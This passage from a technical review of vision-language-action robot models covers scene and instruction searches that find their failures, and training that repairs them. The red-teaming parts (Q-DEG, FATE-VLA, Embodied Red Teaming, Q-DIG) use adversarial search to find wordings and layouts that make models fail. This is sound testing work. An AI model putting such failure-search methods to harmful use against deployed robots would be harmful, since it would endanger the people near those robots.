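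These embeddings contain between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, which is too many for a grid. Q-DEG reduces them to two with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the data vary most, and divides the plane into 100 by 100 cells. The two directions capture about half of the variation, so scenes that differ only in the other half can share a cell. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation.

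The search algorithm, CMA-MAE, draws new scenes from a bell-shaped distribution over the scene's numbers. Each cell has a threshold t, and the algorithm ranks a new scene by its improvement, F − t. It then shifts the distribution towards the scenes with the largest improvements. When a scene beats the threshold of its cell, the threshold rises:

new t = (1 − α)t + αF, with α = 0.1 in Q-DEG

Suppose a cell's threshold starts at 0 and the search keeps finding scenes there that score 0.75. The first scene counts as an improvement of 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075, so the second counts as an improvement of only 0.675. After eleven such scenes, the next one counts for 0.75 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.24. A scene in an empty cell that makes the robot fail only once in four attempts counts for 0.25, so it now ranks higher. The search therefore moves away from a weakness it has already found many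 times.

### How much variety helps the search

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two simpler searches, giving each 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes. Random variation draws scenes close to the LIBERO defaults without using earlier results. CMA-ES, the pure failure search, moves its distribution towards failures but does not reward novelty. They tested all three searches on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces actions as tokens; OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned with a revised method; and π0.5.

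CMA-ES found about as many feasibly adversarial scenes as Q-DEG, except for π0.5, the hardest model to make fail, where Q-DEG found more. CMA-ES's scenes clustered around a few arrangements, while Q-DEG's were the most varied for all three models. Zhao and colleagues measured variety with DINOv2, a separate image network, which makes the comparison fairer because Q-DEG used the VLA's own embeddings to spread out its scenes.

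A further test shows why the search has to stay near the limit of the model's ability. When the researchers drew every parameter evenly from its full valid range, the models failed consistently in most scenes. On average over three runs, this sampling produced no usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5.

Variety made much less difference to the number of failures in another adaptive search, which Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) present in *FATE-VLA*. Their program trains a small model on the test results so far, to predict from an object's type, position and orientation whether the robot will fail. One version of the search chooses the candidate scene with the highest value of

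αp + (1 − α)d

where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the scaled distance to the nearest scene already tested. The weight α is i/N at test i of N, up to a maximum of 0.85. In a run of 200 tests, the two terms have equal weight at test 100, and from test 170 onwards the predicted failure counts for 85 per cent.

Over ten runs per method, the best version of the search for each model raised the share of failed tests from 35.6 to 65.3 per cent for GR00T-N1.6, from 54.0 to 73.7 for π0 and from 36.7 to 60.0 for EO-1. OpenVLA already failed 95.3 per cent of random tests, so its failure rate had little room to rise. Choosing scenes only for their distance from earlier ones added at most 1.5 points to the random rate for the first three models. Kanwal and colleagues describe the GR00T result as a fall in the model's success rate from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent, but the rate fell because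 the search put more hard scenes into the test, not because the model changed.

All these tests used a single pick-up task and seven objects in simulation. FATE-VLA also runs each scene only once, so it cannot distinguish scenes where the robot always fails from scenes where it sometimes succeeds. Kanwal and colleagues trained only the failure predictor on the results, not a robot model, so they did not test whether the extra failures would make good training data. Q-DEG's variety mattered most for that use.

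### Training on the model's own shortest success

Q-DEG trains the model by self-imitation. For each feasibly adversarial scene, the method takes the shortest of the model's successful attempts and uses it as a demonstration for behaviour cloning. It also adds 10 per cent of the original training data to limit forgetting. Nobody has to steer the robot through the new scenes, and the simulator determines which attempts succeeded.

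If the model picks up the bowl in one attempt out of four, it can already produce the right movements in that scene, but not reliably. Training on the successful attempt makes those movements more likely. If several attempts succeed, the shortest probably contains the fewest hesitations and missed grasps, but a longer one, in which the robot dropped the bowl and picked it up again, might have taught the model how to recover.

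Zhao and colleagues trained each model for 10,000 steps with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They trained separate copies on the successes from random variation, CMA-ES and Q-DEG. For each search, they held out 20 per cent of the hard scenes for testing and excluded attempts in those scenes from training.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with a column for each version of the model and a row for each set of test scenes. Every search ran separately against each model, so the hard scenes for π0-FAST differ from those for π0.5.

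| Model and test scenes | Before training | Trained on random variation | Trained on CMA-ES scenes | Trained on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, default tasks | 96.80 | 68.60 | 82.60 | 89.60 |
| π0-FAST, random variation | 29.15 | 39.40 | 37.79 | 48.73 |
| π0-FAST, CMA-ES | 27.90 | 38.46 | 24.81 | 29.82 |
| π0-FAST, Q-DEG | 54.83 | 51.28 | 36.89 | 56.13 |
| **π0-FAST, average** | 52.17 | 49.44 | 45.52 | 56.07 |
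| OpenVLA-OFT, default tasks | 96.20 | 94.80 | 86.70 | 93.80 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, random variation | 56.25 | 82.29 | 68.75 | 78.13 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, CMA-ES | 45.75 | 52.52 | 48.27 | 75.79 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Q-DEG | 47.19 | 50.77 | 55.61 | 69.13 |
| **OpenVLA-OFT, average** | 61.35 | 70.10 | 64.83 | 79.21 |
| π0.5, default tasks | 98.40 | 85.60 | 93.60 | 95.60 |
| π0.5, random variation | 77.38 | 77.98 | 83.33 | 88.09 |
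| π0.5, CMA-ES | 54.98 | 49.39 | 69.17 | 58.00 |
| π0.5, Q-DEG | 38.03 | 61.82 | 70.45 | 81.81 |
| **π0.5, average** | 67.20 | 68.70 | 79.14 | 80.88 |

The largest gain is for π0.5 on Q-DEG's own held-out scenes, where its success rate rose from 38.03 to 81.81 per cent. Training on CMA-ES scenes raised it to 70.45 per cent on the same test, and training on the widely sampled scenes to 71.67. Self-imitation in hard scenes from a cruder source therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement, and Q-DEG's search for the remaining ten points. On the scenes that CMA-ES found, π0.5 succeeded 69.17 per cent of the time after training on CMA-ES data, compared with 58.00 per cent after training on Q-DEG data.

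The evidence for variety is stronger with OpenVLA-OFT. Training on Q-DEG scenes raised its success rate on CMA-ES's held-out scenes from 45.75 to 75.79 per cent, whereas training on CMA-ES's own scenes raised it only to 48.27 per cent. The number of scenes is unlikely to explain the difference, because CMA-ES found about as many for this model as Q-DEG did. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to overcommitment, in which a model trained on a few clusters of similar scenes adapts to those clusters and does worse on other scenes.

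Q-DEG raised π0-FAST's success rate on Q-DEG's own scenes only from 54.83 to 56.13 per cent. Even with 1,000 rollouts per version, the standard error of this 1.3-point difference would be over 2 points. The model had room to improve, since it still failed in more than two out of five attempts. The training may have damaged skills it needed in every scene, as both other training sets lowered its score on this test and all three lowered it on the default tasks. On randomly varied scenes, however, Q-DEG raised π0-FAST's success rate by almost 20 points.

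The untrained π0.5's score on the randomly varied scenes must come from fresh rollouts, not from the four attempts that Q-DEG used to select the scenes. The score was 77.38 per cent, but a selected scene has at most three successes in four attempts, so the original attempts could not average more than 75 per cent. The other scores before training are probably fresh too, because the paper describes the same procedure for all the held-out scenes, with four trials in each. Reusing the original attempts would have been misleading, because some scenes would have been selected only because the model had bad luck there, and a retest would show an improvement even without training.

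### Real-arm trials after training in simulation

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the improvement carried over to a real robot, a Kinova JACO arm. The arm had to reach for a bowl, which was at the centre of the table in the first task and next to a plate in the second. They built a simulated copy of both tasks and trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. Each search then had 832 simulated rollouts to find hard scenes, and a copy of the model trained on the successful rollouts for another 10,000 steps. The base model also trained for another 10,000 steps, on the original demonstrations, so longer training alone cannot explain a difference between the models.

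The real-world test included 20 trials for each combination of model and task, or 160 trials across the four models. The researchers report that the model trained with Q-DEG outperformed the other three, though they mainly discuss where the gripper ended up. In the second task, the base model frequently moved towards an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, and the model trained on CMA-ES scenes often stopped to the lower right of the bowl. The model trained with Q-DEG moved to the bowl more consistently. This pattern supports the explanation that the other models had partly learned fixed locations from their training scenes.

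A trial counted as a success if the gripper reached a position around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The test therefore measures whether the arm finds the right bowl, not whether it can lift or carry it. Twenty trials is also a small sample. If two models both had a true success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates would be about 16 percentage points.

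### What the models forgot

Every training set lowered success rates on the default LIBERO tasks. With Q-DEG, the losses were 7.2 percentage points for π0-FAST, 2.4 for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.8 for π0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe these losses as minor, but over 500 rollouts per model, failures rose from 16 to 52 for π0-FAST and from 8 to 22 for π0.5.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the robot meets hard scenes. Training improves π0.5's overall performance if scenes like Q-DEG's make up more than about 6 per cent of its work and the rest resembles the default tasks. For π0-FAST, the share must exceed about 85 per cent. This difference is hard to see from the averages in the table because the three hard sets account for three-quarters of the weight.

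These losses seem to conflict with the title of a March 2026 paper by Liu, Kim and colleagues, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*. The team taught π0 and GR00T N1.5 the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite one after another. While learning each new task, the models also trained on a stored sample of data from earlier tasks, a method called experience replay. The team measured forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate after the model had learned later tasks.

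When 20 per cent of each earlier task's data was kept for replay, GR00T lost an average of 2.7 points on old tasks across four suites, while π0 gained 1.6. Three smaller policies without pretraining lost 12.7 to 24.5 points. With 2 per cent kept, the pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the smaller ones 40 to 50. With no stored data, the pretrained models lost 56 to 76 points on the two suites in that comparison. Penalising changes to important weights, a version of the third term in the training objective given earlier, hardly helped. The resistance to forgetting that Liu and colleagues report therefore depends on replaying old data.

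Q-DEG adds 10 per cent of the original data, and its losses of 2.4 to 7.2 points fall between the results for 20 and 2 per cent. The two papers' results are therefore compatible, but the comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues added new tasks, while Zhao and colleagues trained on altered versions of the same ones. The losses also depend on more than the amount of old data. With random variation, which used the same training procedure as Q-DEG, π0-FAST lost 28.2 points on the default tasks and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 1.4.

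A model's success rate on a task can drop even though the skill remains in its weights. Liu and colleagues retrained π0 on an earlier task, starting from the vision-language part of the model saved after it had trained on the next task. It regained its best success rate in 6 to 11 per cent of the original training steps, while a small policy without pretraining needed 33 to 187 per cent. A developer whose model has lost a few points on ordinary tables could therefore probably recover them by training briefly on the old demonstrations, though this might undo some of the improvement in hard scenes.

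### Failures that self-imitation cannot repair

Self-imitation can make a rare success common, but it has nothing to copy if the model never succeeds. Suppose the cup robot picks up the cup in one attempt out of four at a 65-centimetre table. Q-DEG gives this scene a high score, and the robot trains on its successful attempt. At a 50-centimetre table, its gripper always closes above the cup. This scene scores zero, so the search gets no reward for finding it, and the training data contain no example of the lower reach the robot needs.

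Training at 65 centimetres might still help somewhat at 50, because networks often generalise to nearby cases. Q-DEG's evaluation does not test this, because the same selection removed every scene where the untrained model failed all four attempts from the hard scenes held out for testing. The success rates in the table therefore exclude the most severe failures, both before and after training.

This matters more for weaker models. In the widely sampled scenes, π0-FAST never produced the mixture of successes and failures that Q-DEG requires, so Zhao and colleagues could not train π0-FAST on those scenes. They also acknowledge that Q-DEG doesn't use failed attempts to learn which actions to avoid. But a record of a failed attempt, such as the gripper closing above the cup, doesn't contain the correct movement. If the robot never completes a task, that movement has to come from another source,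 such as the human demonstrations in RoboART's repair.

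## Robots that ignore their instructions, and counterfactual instructions as training data

Q-DEG and FATE-VLA leave the instruction unchanged, so a robot can pass many of their tests without using it. If every kitchen in the training data had one cup and one tray, the camera image would be enough to determine the movement, and the robot might carry the cup to the tray even when asked to put the cup in the sink.

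### Nonsense, blank and changed instructions

One LIBERO task asks the robot to pick up salad dressing and place it in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced that instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the robot still picked up the dressing, with almost the same movements. When they kept the instruction but swapped the dressing for alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper still went to the usual place and closed on air.

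These examples come from individual rollouts, whereas LIBERO-PRO measures success rates after changing the standard tasks in five ways: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Models with success rates over 90 per cent on the standard tasks fell as low as zero when objects were repositioned or the task changed, even if the new task combined parts of tasks from the training data. With repositioned objects on LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 still succeeded in 38 per cent of trials, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. The paper's introduction describes severe sensitivity to paraphrased instructions, but its results section describes apparent stability.

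*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 10,030 tasks with seven kinds of change, one of which is having a language model reword the instruction. One reworded instruction calls the plate "the flat surface used for holding food". Rewording lowered success rates by an average of 25.3 percentage points across ten models, the second-smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent, and the original OpenVLA's from 76.5 to 26.8 per cent.

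If rewording an instruction barely lowers a model's success rate, the model may understand many wordings, or it may hardly use the words. Fei and colleagues ran two more tests to find out which. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely changed on LIBERO-Object but fell markedly on LIBERO-Long. When they changed the goal in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success rates dropped almost to zero. In the recordings, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training, when told to pick up the butter, which suggests that it ignored the instruction rather than fumbled the grasp.

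Rewording the instructions lowered performance for most models, so Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong for most of them. Many of these models probably use the instruction as a label for a memorised task. A familiar label selects the task more reliably than an unfamiliar one, and the label makes little difference where the scene allows only one known task.

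Newer models score better on reworded instructions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2 per cent on the language part of LIBERO-Plus and 87.8 per cent overall. But a model that ignored the instruction would also do well on rewordings, so this score isn't evidence that a robot follows instructions. LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks are a better test of this. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the LIBERO-PRO protocol of scoring them separately from paraphrases, with 200 rollouts for each combination of suite and change.

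### One scene, two instructions

Most robot datasets make it easy for a model to ignore its instructions. LIBERO has one instruction per task, and in three of the four usual suites the starting image reveals the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained with the instructions hidden succeeded in 44.6 per cent of rollouts on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same kind of model trained with them.

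The training objective explains this. Behaviour cloning adds a loss of −log p for each example, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the recorded action. Suppose an image shows a robot holding a cup, with a tray to its left and a sink to its right. The table compares the lowest possible loss for a network that uses the instruction with the lowest for one that sees only the image.

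| Training examples for this image | With the instruction | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the cup on the tray": move left | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus "Set the mug down on the tray": move left | 0 | 0 |
| "Put the cup on the tray": move left; "Put the cup in the sink": move right, equally often | 0 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |

In the first two cases, a network that always moves left has no remaining error, so training does not push it to connect the words to the movement. The paraphrase adds a sentence but no new action. With the sink instruction, an image-only network can do no better than give each direction a probability of one half, so the network must use the words to reduce the loss further.

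The tray and sink examples form a counterfactual pair, two cases that differ in one factor that should change the robot's behaviour. Here the factor is the instruction, while in a pair of driving scenes it could be the presence of a pedestrian. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o) measures how much knowing the instruction ℓ reduces uncertainty about the action a once the observation o is known. It is zero for the single instruction and for the paraphrase, and one bit for the tray and sink pair.

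This works only if the images in each pair match. If operators recorded all the sink demonstrations in the evening, the network could predict the move to the right from the darker images and keep ignoring the words. Each pair also covers only two instructions, so the network might learn "tray" and "sink" as two arbitrary codes and still fail when someone asks for the shelf.

### LangGap's new tasks in old scenes

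Hou and Zhao (2026) used the same principle for testing in *LangGap*. They left LIBERO scenes unchanged and wrote 59 new tasks for them, each with a different correct action from the original task. In a scene with k equally frequent tasks, a model that ignores the instruction can succeed in at most 1/k of rollouts on average.

π0.5 succeeded in 93.8 per cent of rollouts on the 40 original tasks and 21.4 per cent on the new ones. The average hides large differences:

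- With a different object to pick up, it succeeded in 29.3 per cent of rollouts.
- With a new drawer action, such as opening the drawer instead of moving a bowl, it reached 31.7 per cent.
- When the instruction described the position of a second, identical bowl, it reached 11 per cent, and 9 of the 11 successes came from one task.
- With a new destination, such as the stove instead of the plate, it failed all 260 rollouts.

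Hou and Zhao checked that the simulated arm could physically do each new task. They did not establish that π0.5 had learned the necessary movements, so some of the 72-point gap may come from missing skills.

To fix this, they recorded demonstrations of new tasks with a scripted controller and fine-tuned π0.5 on them with LoRA. Success rates are percentages, and every test uses tasks from the training set.

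| Training tasks | New tasks tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | the same 1 | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 5 new, 1 original | the same 5 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| 5 new, 40 original | the same 5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 new | the same 16 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 new, 40 original | the same 16 | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The paper's abstract reports the first result as a rise from 0 to 90 per cent, although its results table starts at 3.75. The 90 per cent is 9 successes in 10 rollouts, after training on 56 demonstrations. This result is not evidence that the model began to use language. The training set contained a single instruction, so a network that ignored the words and always did the new task would score just as well. Hou and Zhao attribute the result to memorisation. They could have tested directly whether the repaired model used language by giving it the original instruction in the same scene, but they evaluated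 only the new task.

Five new tasks together reached 28 per cent, and adding the other 39 original tasks cut that to 4 per cent. Hou and Zhao call this dilution. Both runs used the same number of training steps, but the data grew from about 300 demonstrations to about 2,000, so the model trained on each demonstration roughly a seventh as often. Longer training might have recovered part of the loss.

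The run with 16 new tasks is harder to explain, because π0.5 did worse on those tasks after 200,000 steps on about 150 demonstrations per task than it had before training. Hou and Zhao suggest that the model could solve some of them before this training because they resembled original tasks, and that it lost this ability when trained without the original data. They conclude that current VLA models are fundamentally limited in how many instructions they can learn for similar scenes.

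The researchers' own results give reasons for doubt. LIBERO-Goal puts ten tasks in one scene, and π0.5 scored 97 per cent there before any of this training, so it can learn at least ten instructions for the same image. When the training mix contained all 40 original tasks, success on those tasks still fell from 93.8 to 85.5 per cent, which missing data cannot explain. A poor training setup would produce both problems. The researchers used one consumer graphics card and batches of eight examples. A larger run could show whether the model or the training setup is the limit.

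On the full set of 59 new tasks, the two models trained on the larger mixes scored 22.8 and 20.4 per cent, no real change from 21.4. Scores on new destinations rose from zero to only 5 or 6 per cent. LangGap therefore works as a repair for one memorised task, but has not been shown to improve instruction following in general.

### CAST: new instructions for old recordings

Collecting a counterfactual pair normally means recording the same scene twice. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generated the second half of each pair from existing recordings. They worked mainly with navigation data, in which wheeled and legged robots drive or walk through buildings and streets. Most of these recordings have no instructions, and the robot usually just carries on along the path. The procedure has five steps:

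1. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looks at images from a recording and writes several instructions that the robot could have been following. A second pass removes those that contradict its movements.
2. A simple program cuts the recording into short segments with basic commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on how quickly the robot's heading changes.
3. At the boundary between two segments, Gemini proposes something else the robot could have done, with the matching basic command. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the alternative might be to go left towards a door.
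4. A small network trained to carry out basic commands produces the next eight steps of movement for the alternative.
5. A 3-billion-parameter VLA trains on the original recordings and the alternative endings together.

The small network in the fourth step can follow its commands because the program derived them from the movements. "Turn left" always goes with a left turn, whatever the camera shows, so the command is useful at every step of training.

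Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on the mutual information from the cup example. If c is the basic command,

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the command given only the image, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the instruction is also known. The bound holds because the command is computed from the action, so it cannot carry more information about the instruction than the action does. If a hallway image has two equally common continuations, straight ahead and left towards a door, the first term is one bit. If each instruction fits only one command, the second term is zero, so the instruction must carry at least one bit of information about the action.

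Wrong labels weaken the bound quickly. If 30 per cent of the movements in this example were labelled with the opposite command, the bound would fall to 0.12 bits. Eleven people checked 440 of CAST's labels and judged about 60 per cent of the instructions for original movements correct, and about 70 per cent of those for alternatives. Most errors were less damaging than a swapped command. Gemini usually named real objects and the right direction but got the movement's relation to the scene wrong, so a proposed turn might end in a collision.

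The researchers tested the resulting model on a small wheeled robot in office hallways, a kitchen and a park, with 27 instructions such as moving along a particular wall. The comparison model was trained on the same recordings and the instructions from the first step, but without the alternatives. The paper reports that CAST's success rate was 27 per cent higher and also that it roughly doubled. Both can be true only if the gain was 27 percentage points, from about 27 per cent to about 54 per cent.

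This comparison is close to a test of paraphrases against counterfactuals. After filtering, each original recording had about four instructions, all paired with the same movements. Even with this varied wording, the comparison model drove in a generic way and largely ignored its instructions. But the CAST model also trained on 86,000 additional action sequences, so more varied movement may explain part of its lead.

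The researchers repeated the experiment with a robot arm, using 60,000 recordings and 500,000 generated alternatives. When the scene offered several plausible actions, CAST again roughly doubled the success rate across 60 trials per model. The standard model often wavered between two possible destinations, such as a pot and a cloth. When the scene offered only one plausible task, the two models did about equally well, as the loss calculation predicts.

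CAST generates new actions but no new images. The training data contain the image at the point where the robot could turn left, but not the images it would have seen after turning. This may be one reason the robot's success rate fell from 63 to 37 per cent in the morning trials when a person walked in front of it. It often avoided the person and then failed to return to its task.

### Searching for wordings that fail

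The cup robot could learn to tell the tray from the sink and still fail when someone says "pop that mug on the tray". Karnik, Hong and colleagues automated the search for such wordings in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024), which predates most of the work described here. They gave GPT-4o an image of the scene and a short task description, and asked for instructions that would be hard for the robot. They ran the robot on each instruction and added the failures to the prompt as examples for the next round. To keep the wordings varied, they had GPT-4o write five sets of instructions each round and kept the most diverse set.

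The success rate of 3D-Diffuser, a smaller policy, fell from 90 to 53 per cent on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with instructions written by people. On RLBench, whose instructions come from templates, it fell from 79 to 3 per cent. Karnik and colleagues suggest that the template wording left the policy almost unable to handle other phrasings. Another model, GR-1, also failed on many of the wordings, although it had not been used in the search for them. The researchers proposed adding failed instructions to the training data but did not train on them.

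A search that rewards failure alone can drift towards sentences nobody would say, much as a scene search can put the cup out of reach. Q-DIG, the instruction search in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, therefore scores an instruction by

J = p(1 − p)

where p is the success rate with that instruction. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Q-DIG keeps the best instruction for each of eight styles, including slang, rare words, needless adverbs and step-by-step directions. In a user study, people judged its instructions more natural than those from the earlier method. Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, an entry in a software company's database, describes another diversity-aware search from 2026 and lists π0 and OpenVLA among the affected models.

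Q-DIG then trains on the instructions it finds, without recording new demonstrations. For each task, it divides the 50 existing demonstrations into nine groups, gives each of eight groups a generated instruction, and keeps the original instruction for the ninth. The researchers report higher success rates on wordings left out of training, in simulation and on a real robot.

These are paraphrases, which alone would not stop a robot from ignoring its instructions. But the LIBERO experiments used LIBERO-Goal, where the ten tasks share a scene and so already form counterfactual pairs. In the other suites the researchers tried, the models solved the tasks from the images alone. In LIBERO-Goal, the pairs make the model use the instruction, and the paraphrases teach it which differences in wording don't matter.

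Fei and colleagues also included reworded instructions in a training set of over 20,000 varied demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on new rewordings rose from 81.0 to 85.8 per cent, far less than its rise from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent on new camera positions. The rewording test measures whether the robot can still do a task when the instruction is phrased differently. They did not repeat the changed-goal test after training.

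### Broad data in mid-training, narrow data in post-training

LangGap added a few tasks to a finished model, while CAST relabelled a whole dataset before training a robot policy on it. The difference in results could come from the stage of training as much as from the labels. Lin, Arora and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, examined the timing in 2026. Co-training means training on the target robot's demonstrations together with other kinds of data. They compared 89 VLA policies over 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts, with the extra data in one of three places:

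- in a single phase, mixed with the robot's own demonstrations;
- in a first phase only, before the demonstrations, which corresponds to mid-training;
- in both the first phase and the second.

Their real-robot language test suits this purpose well. Each of 15 table layouts held six to eight objects and came with three different instructions, so a policy that ignored them could not do well on all three. The test gives credit for partly completed tasks, which makes its scores more lenient than success rates.

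The best time to add data depended on its type. General vision-language data, such as questions about where an object is in an image, improved language following when used in the first phase of training, and improved it further when its use continued alongside the demonstrations. This further gain was clearest for objects absent from the robot's own data. Vision-language data may help for the same reason counterfactual pairs do, because two questions about one image can have different correct answers. Recordings from other robots also helped, but mainly in the first phase. None of these additions significantly changed performance on familiar tasks, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have missed the improvement.

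Lin and colleagues improved language following by adding detailed descriptions to their existing robot recordings, without any new actions, which complicates the case against paraphrases. Descriptions written by a vision-language model helped more than scripted ones. The underlying dataset covers 403 tasks, so instructions probably mattered there already, as they do in LIBERO-Goal. The descriptions also cover short stretches of movement, which ties words to actions more closely than a paraphrase of the whole task would. Like the recordings from other robots, the descriptions helped in the first phase but added nothing in the second.

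Post-training can undo some of this. In a 2026 preprint, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities*, Lin and colleagues found that training on robot data alone eroded the vision-language model's understanding of images and text, while suitable co-training preserved it. Fixing the sink failure with only robot demonstrations may therefore make the robot worse at understanding requests for objects that the demonstrations never show. The preprint also reports that conditioning actions on written reasoning did not improve results in simulation, so the benefit seems to come from what the network learned and not from writing out the reasoning when it acts.

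No experiment here applies both a broad and a narrow repair to the same model and the same failure. LangGap's single-task repair took 56 demonstrations, while the broad training by Lin and colleagues used about 4,000 hours of manipulation data and 50 million vision-language examples. If the sink is the only destination the cup robot gets wrong, a few dozen sink demonstrations mixed with tray demonstrations from the same kitchen are the sensible first attempt. If it also ignores requests for the shelf, the drawer and the box, the LangGap results suggest that adding destinations one at a time will not teach it to follow instructions that name new ones. Narrow training is still needed after broad training. Policies co-trained on the useful kinds of data still needed 200 demonstrations for each new long task, such as packing a string bag, but they learned more from them than policies without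 co-training.

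## Repeated rounds of testing and training on two driving manoeuvres

Self-imitation needs at least one success to copy. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) instead took the correct movements from a rule-based program, so they could also train on scenes where the model always failed. After each round of training, they tested the model again and used the new failure rates to choose which scenes to generate next.

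Their models are driving VLAs, which take camera images and a navigation command and output a planned path, a series of positions half a second apart for the vehicle to follow. The two manoeuvres, which the team chose in advance, were stopping for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle and giving way at a stop sign. Their loop measures which versions of a chosen manoeuvre the model gets wrong, but it can't find weaknesses outside the manoeuvres the team chose.

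### Adding pedestrians to recorded streets

The team's recordings, from the public nuScenes collection, did not include the pedestrian event, and staging it with real people would be dangerous. Luo and colleagues therefore rebuilt 140 recorded street scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs fitted to the camera images. A computer can then render the scene from positions the recording car never occupied. The team added a vehicle parked near the kerb and a pedestrian who walks out from behind it across the car's route. They used 100 scenes for training, 20 for development and 20 for a held-out test set, which they call "sealed".

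The difficulty of an event depends on d, the time to collision in seconds when the pedestrian comes into view. In the standard case, the car is then travelling at 4 metres per second. It covers 2 metres during a reaction delay of half a second and has to stop 1 metre short of the pedestrian, which leaves 4d − 3 metres for braking. Stopping from speed v within distance x takes a deceleration of v²/2x, so the car needs

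a = 16 / (2 × (4d − 3)) = 8 / (4d − 3) metres per second squared

At 2 seconds to collision, the answer is 1.6, which is gentle braking. At 1.1 seconds, it is 5.7, which is close to an emergency stop. The team divided the range from 1.1 to 2 seconds into four bins.

The expert is a short set of driving rules. It slows to 4 metres per second before reaching the parked vehicle, whether or not anyone is behind the vehicle. It starts to brake half a second after a pedestrian appears and drives on once the pedestrian has cleared the route. The team rendered camera images along this drive and paired each image with the path the expert followed next. Training on these pairs is behaviour cloning, with a program as the demonstrator.

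Every pedestrian scene also has a paired control with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. In the control, the expert slows in the same way and then drives past.

### Turning failure rates into quotas

For the first round, the team generated 500 pedestrian scenes, spread about evenly over the four bins. Each later round added 400. To limit forgetting, the team drew 80 per cent of the training samples from ordinary nuScenes driving.

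After each round, the team measured the failure rate m(b) in each bin b on 200 fixed development scenes. They call these rates the failure map. The share of the next round's scenes that goes to bin b is

q(b) = max(m(b), 0.05) / Σ max(m(b′), 0.05)

where the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a model fails in 80 per cent of the hardest scenes, then 40, 20 and 10 per cent in the easier bins. These rates add up to 1.5. The hardest bin receives 0.8/1.5 of the 400 new scenes, or 213, and the others receive 107, 53 and 27. If the failure rate in the easiest bin fell to zero, the formula would use 0.05 instead and still give that bin 14 scenes, so the model would keep practising a few easy cases.

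Q-DEG gives zero to scenes where the robot always fails. Here such scenes get the largest share, which is reasonable only because the team kept only events the expert could solve without braking harder than 8 metres per second squared.

A new version replaced the current one only if it scored higher on the development scenes and met several other conditions. One was that its error on ordinary driving could rise by at most 10 per cent. When the team instead accepted every new version of one model, a fourth round lowered its test score from 0.751 to 0.701.

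### Judging a plan and letting the model drive

In an open-loop test, the expert drives and the model proposes a path that the car never follows. Luo and colleagues stopped the expert's drive at up to twelve moments, gave the model the camera view at each, and checked the path it proposed. An open-loop test of the cup robot would show it images from a good demonstration and check the next movement it proposes.

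In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car. The car follows the first half-second of the model's plan, the renderer produces the new view, and the model plans again. If one plan is slightly too fast, the next starts from a position that the expert never reached. The rollouts in earlier sections are closed-loop tests.

The main open-loop score is the share of checks in which the planned path avoids the pedestrian. The checks run from half a second before the pedestrian appears until the end of the braking. At the start of this period, a plan to continue at 4 metres per second is reasonable, and the expert does the same in the control scene, but the plan will usually count as a collision because the pedestrian is about to step out. The sealed test has 1,089 of these checks over 200 scenes, or between five and six per scene, so a model that responded perfectly to visible pedestrians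 but made no allowance for hidden ones would score only about 0.8.

The team trained three models. AutoVLA is a VLA built on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. ReCogDrive combines a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model with a diffusion planner, and the team trained only the planner. LAW is a planner without a language model. The table gives their scores on the sealed test set.

| Model | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
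|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.261 | 0.396 | 0.519 | 0.544 | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.390 | 0.667 | 0.708 | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.765 |
| LAW | 0.967 | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.791 |

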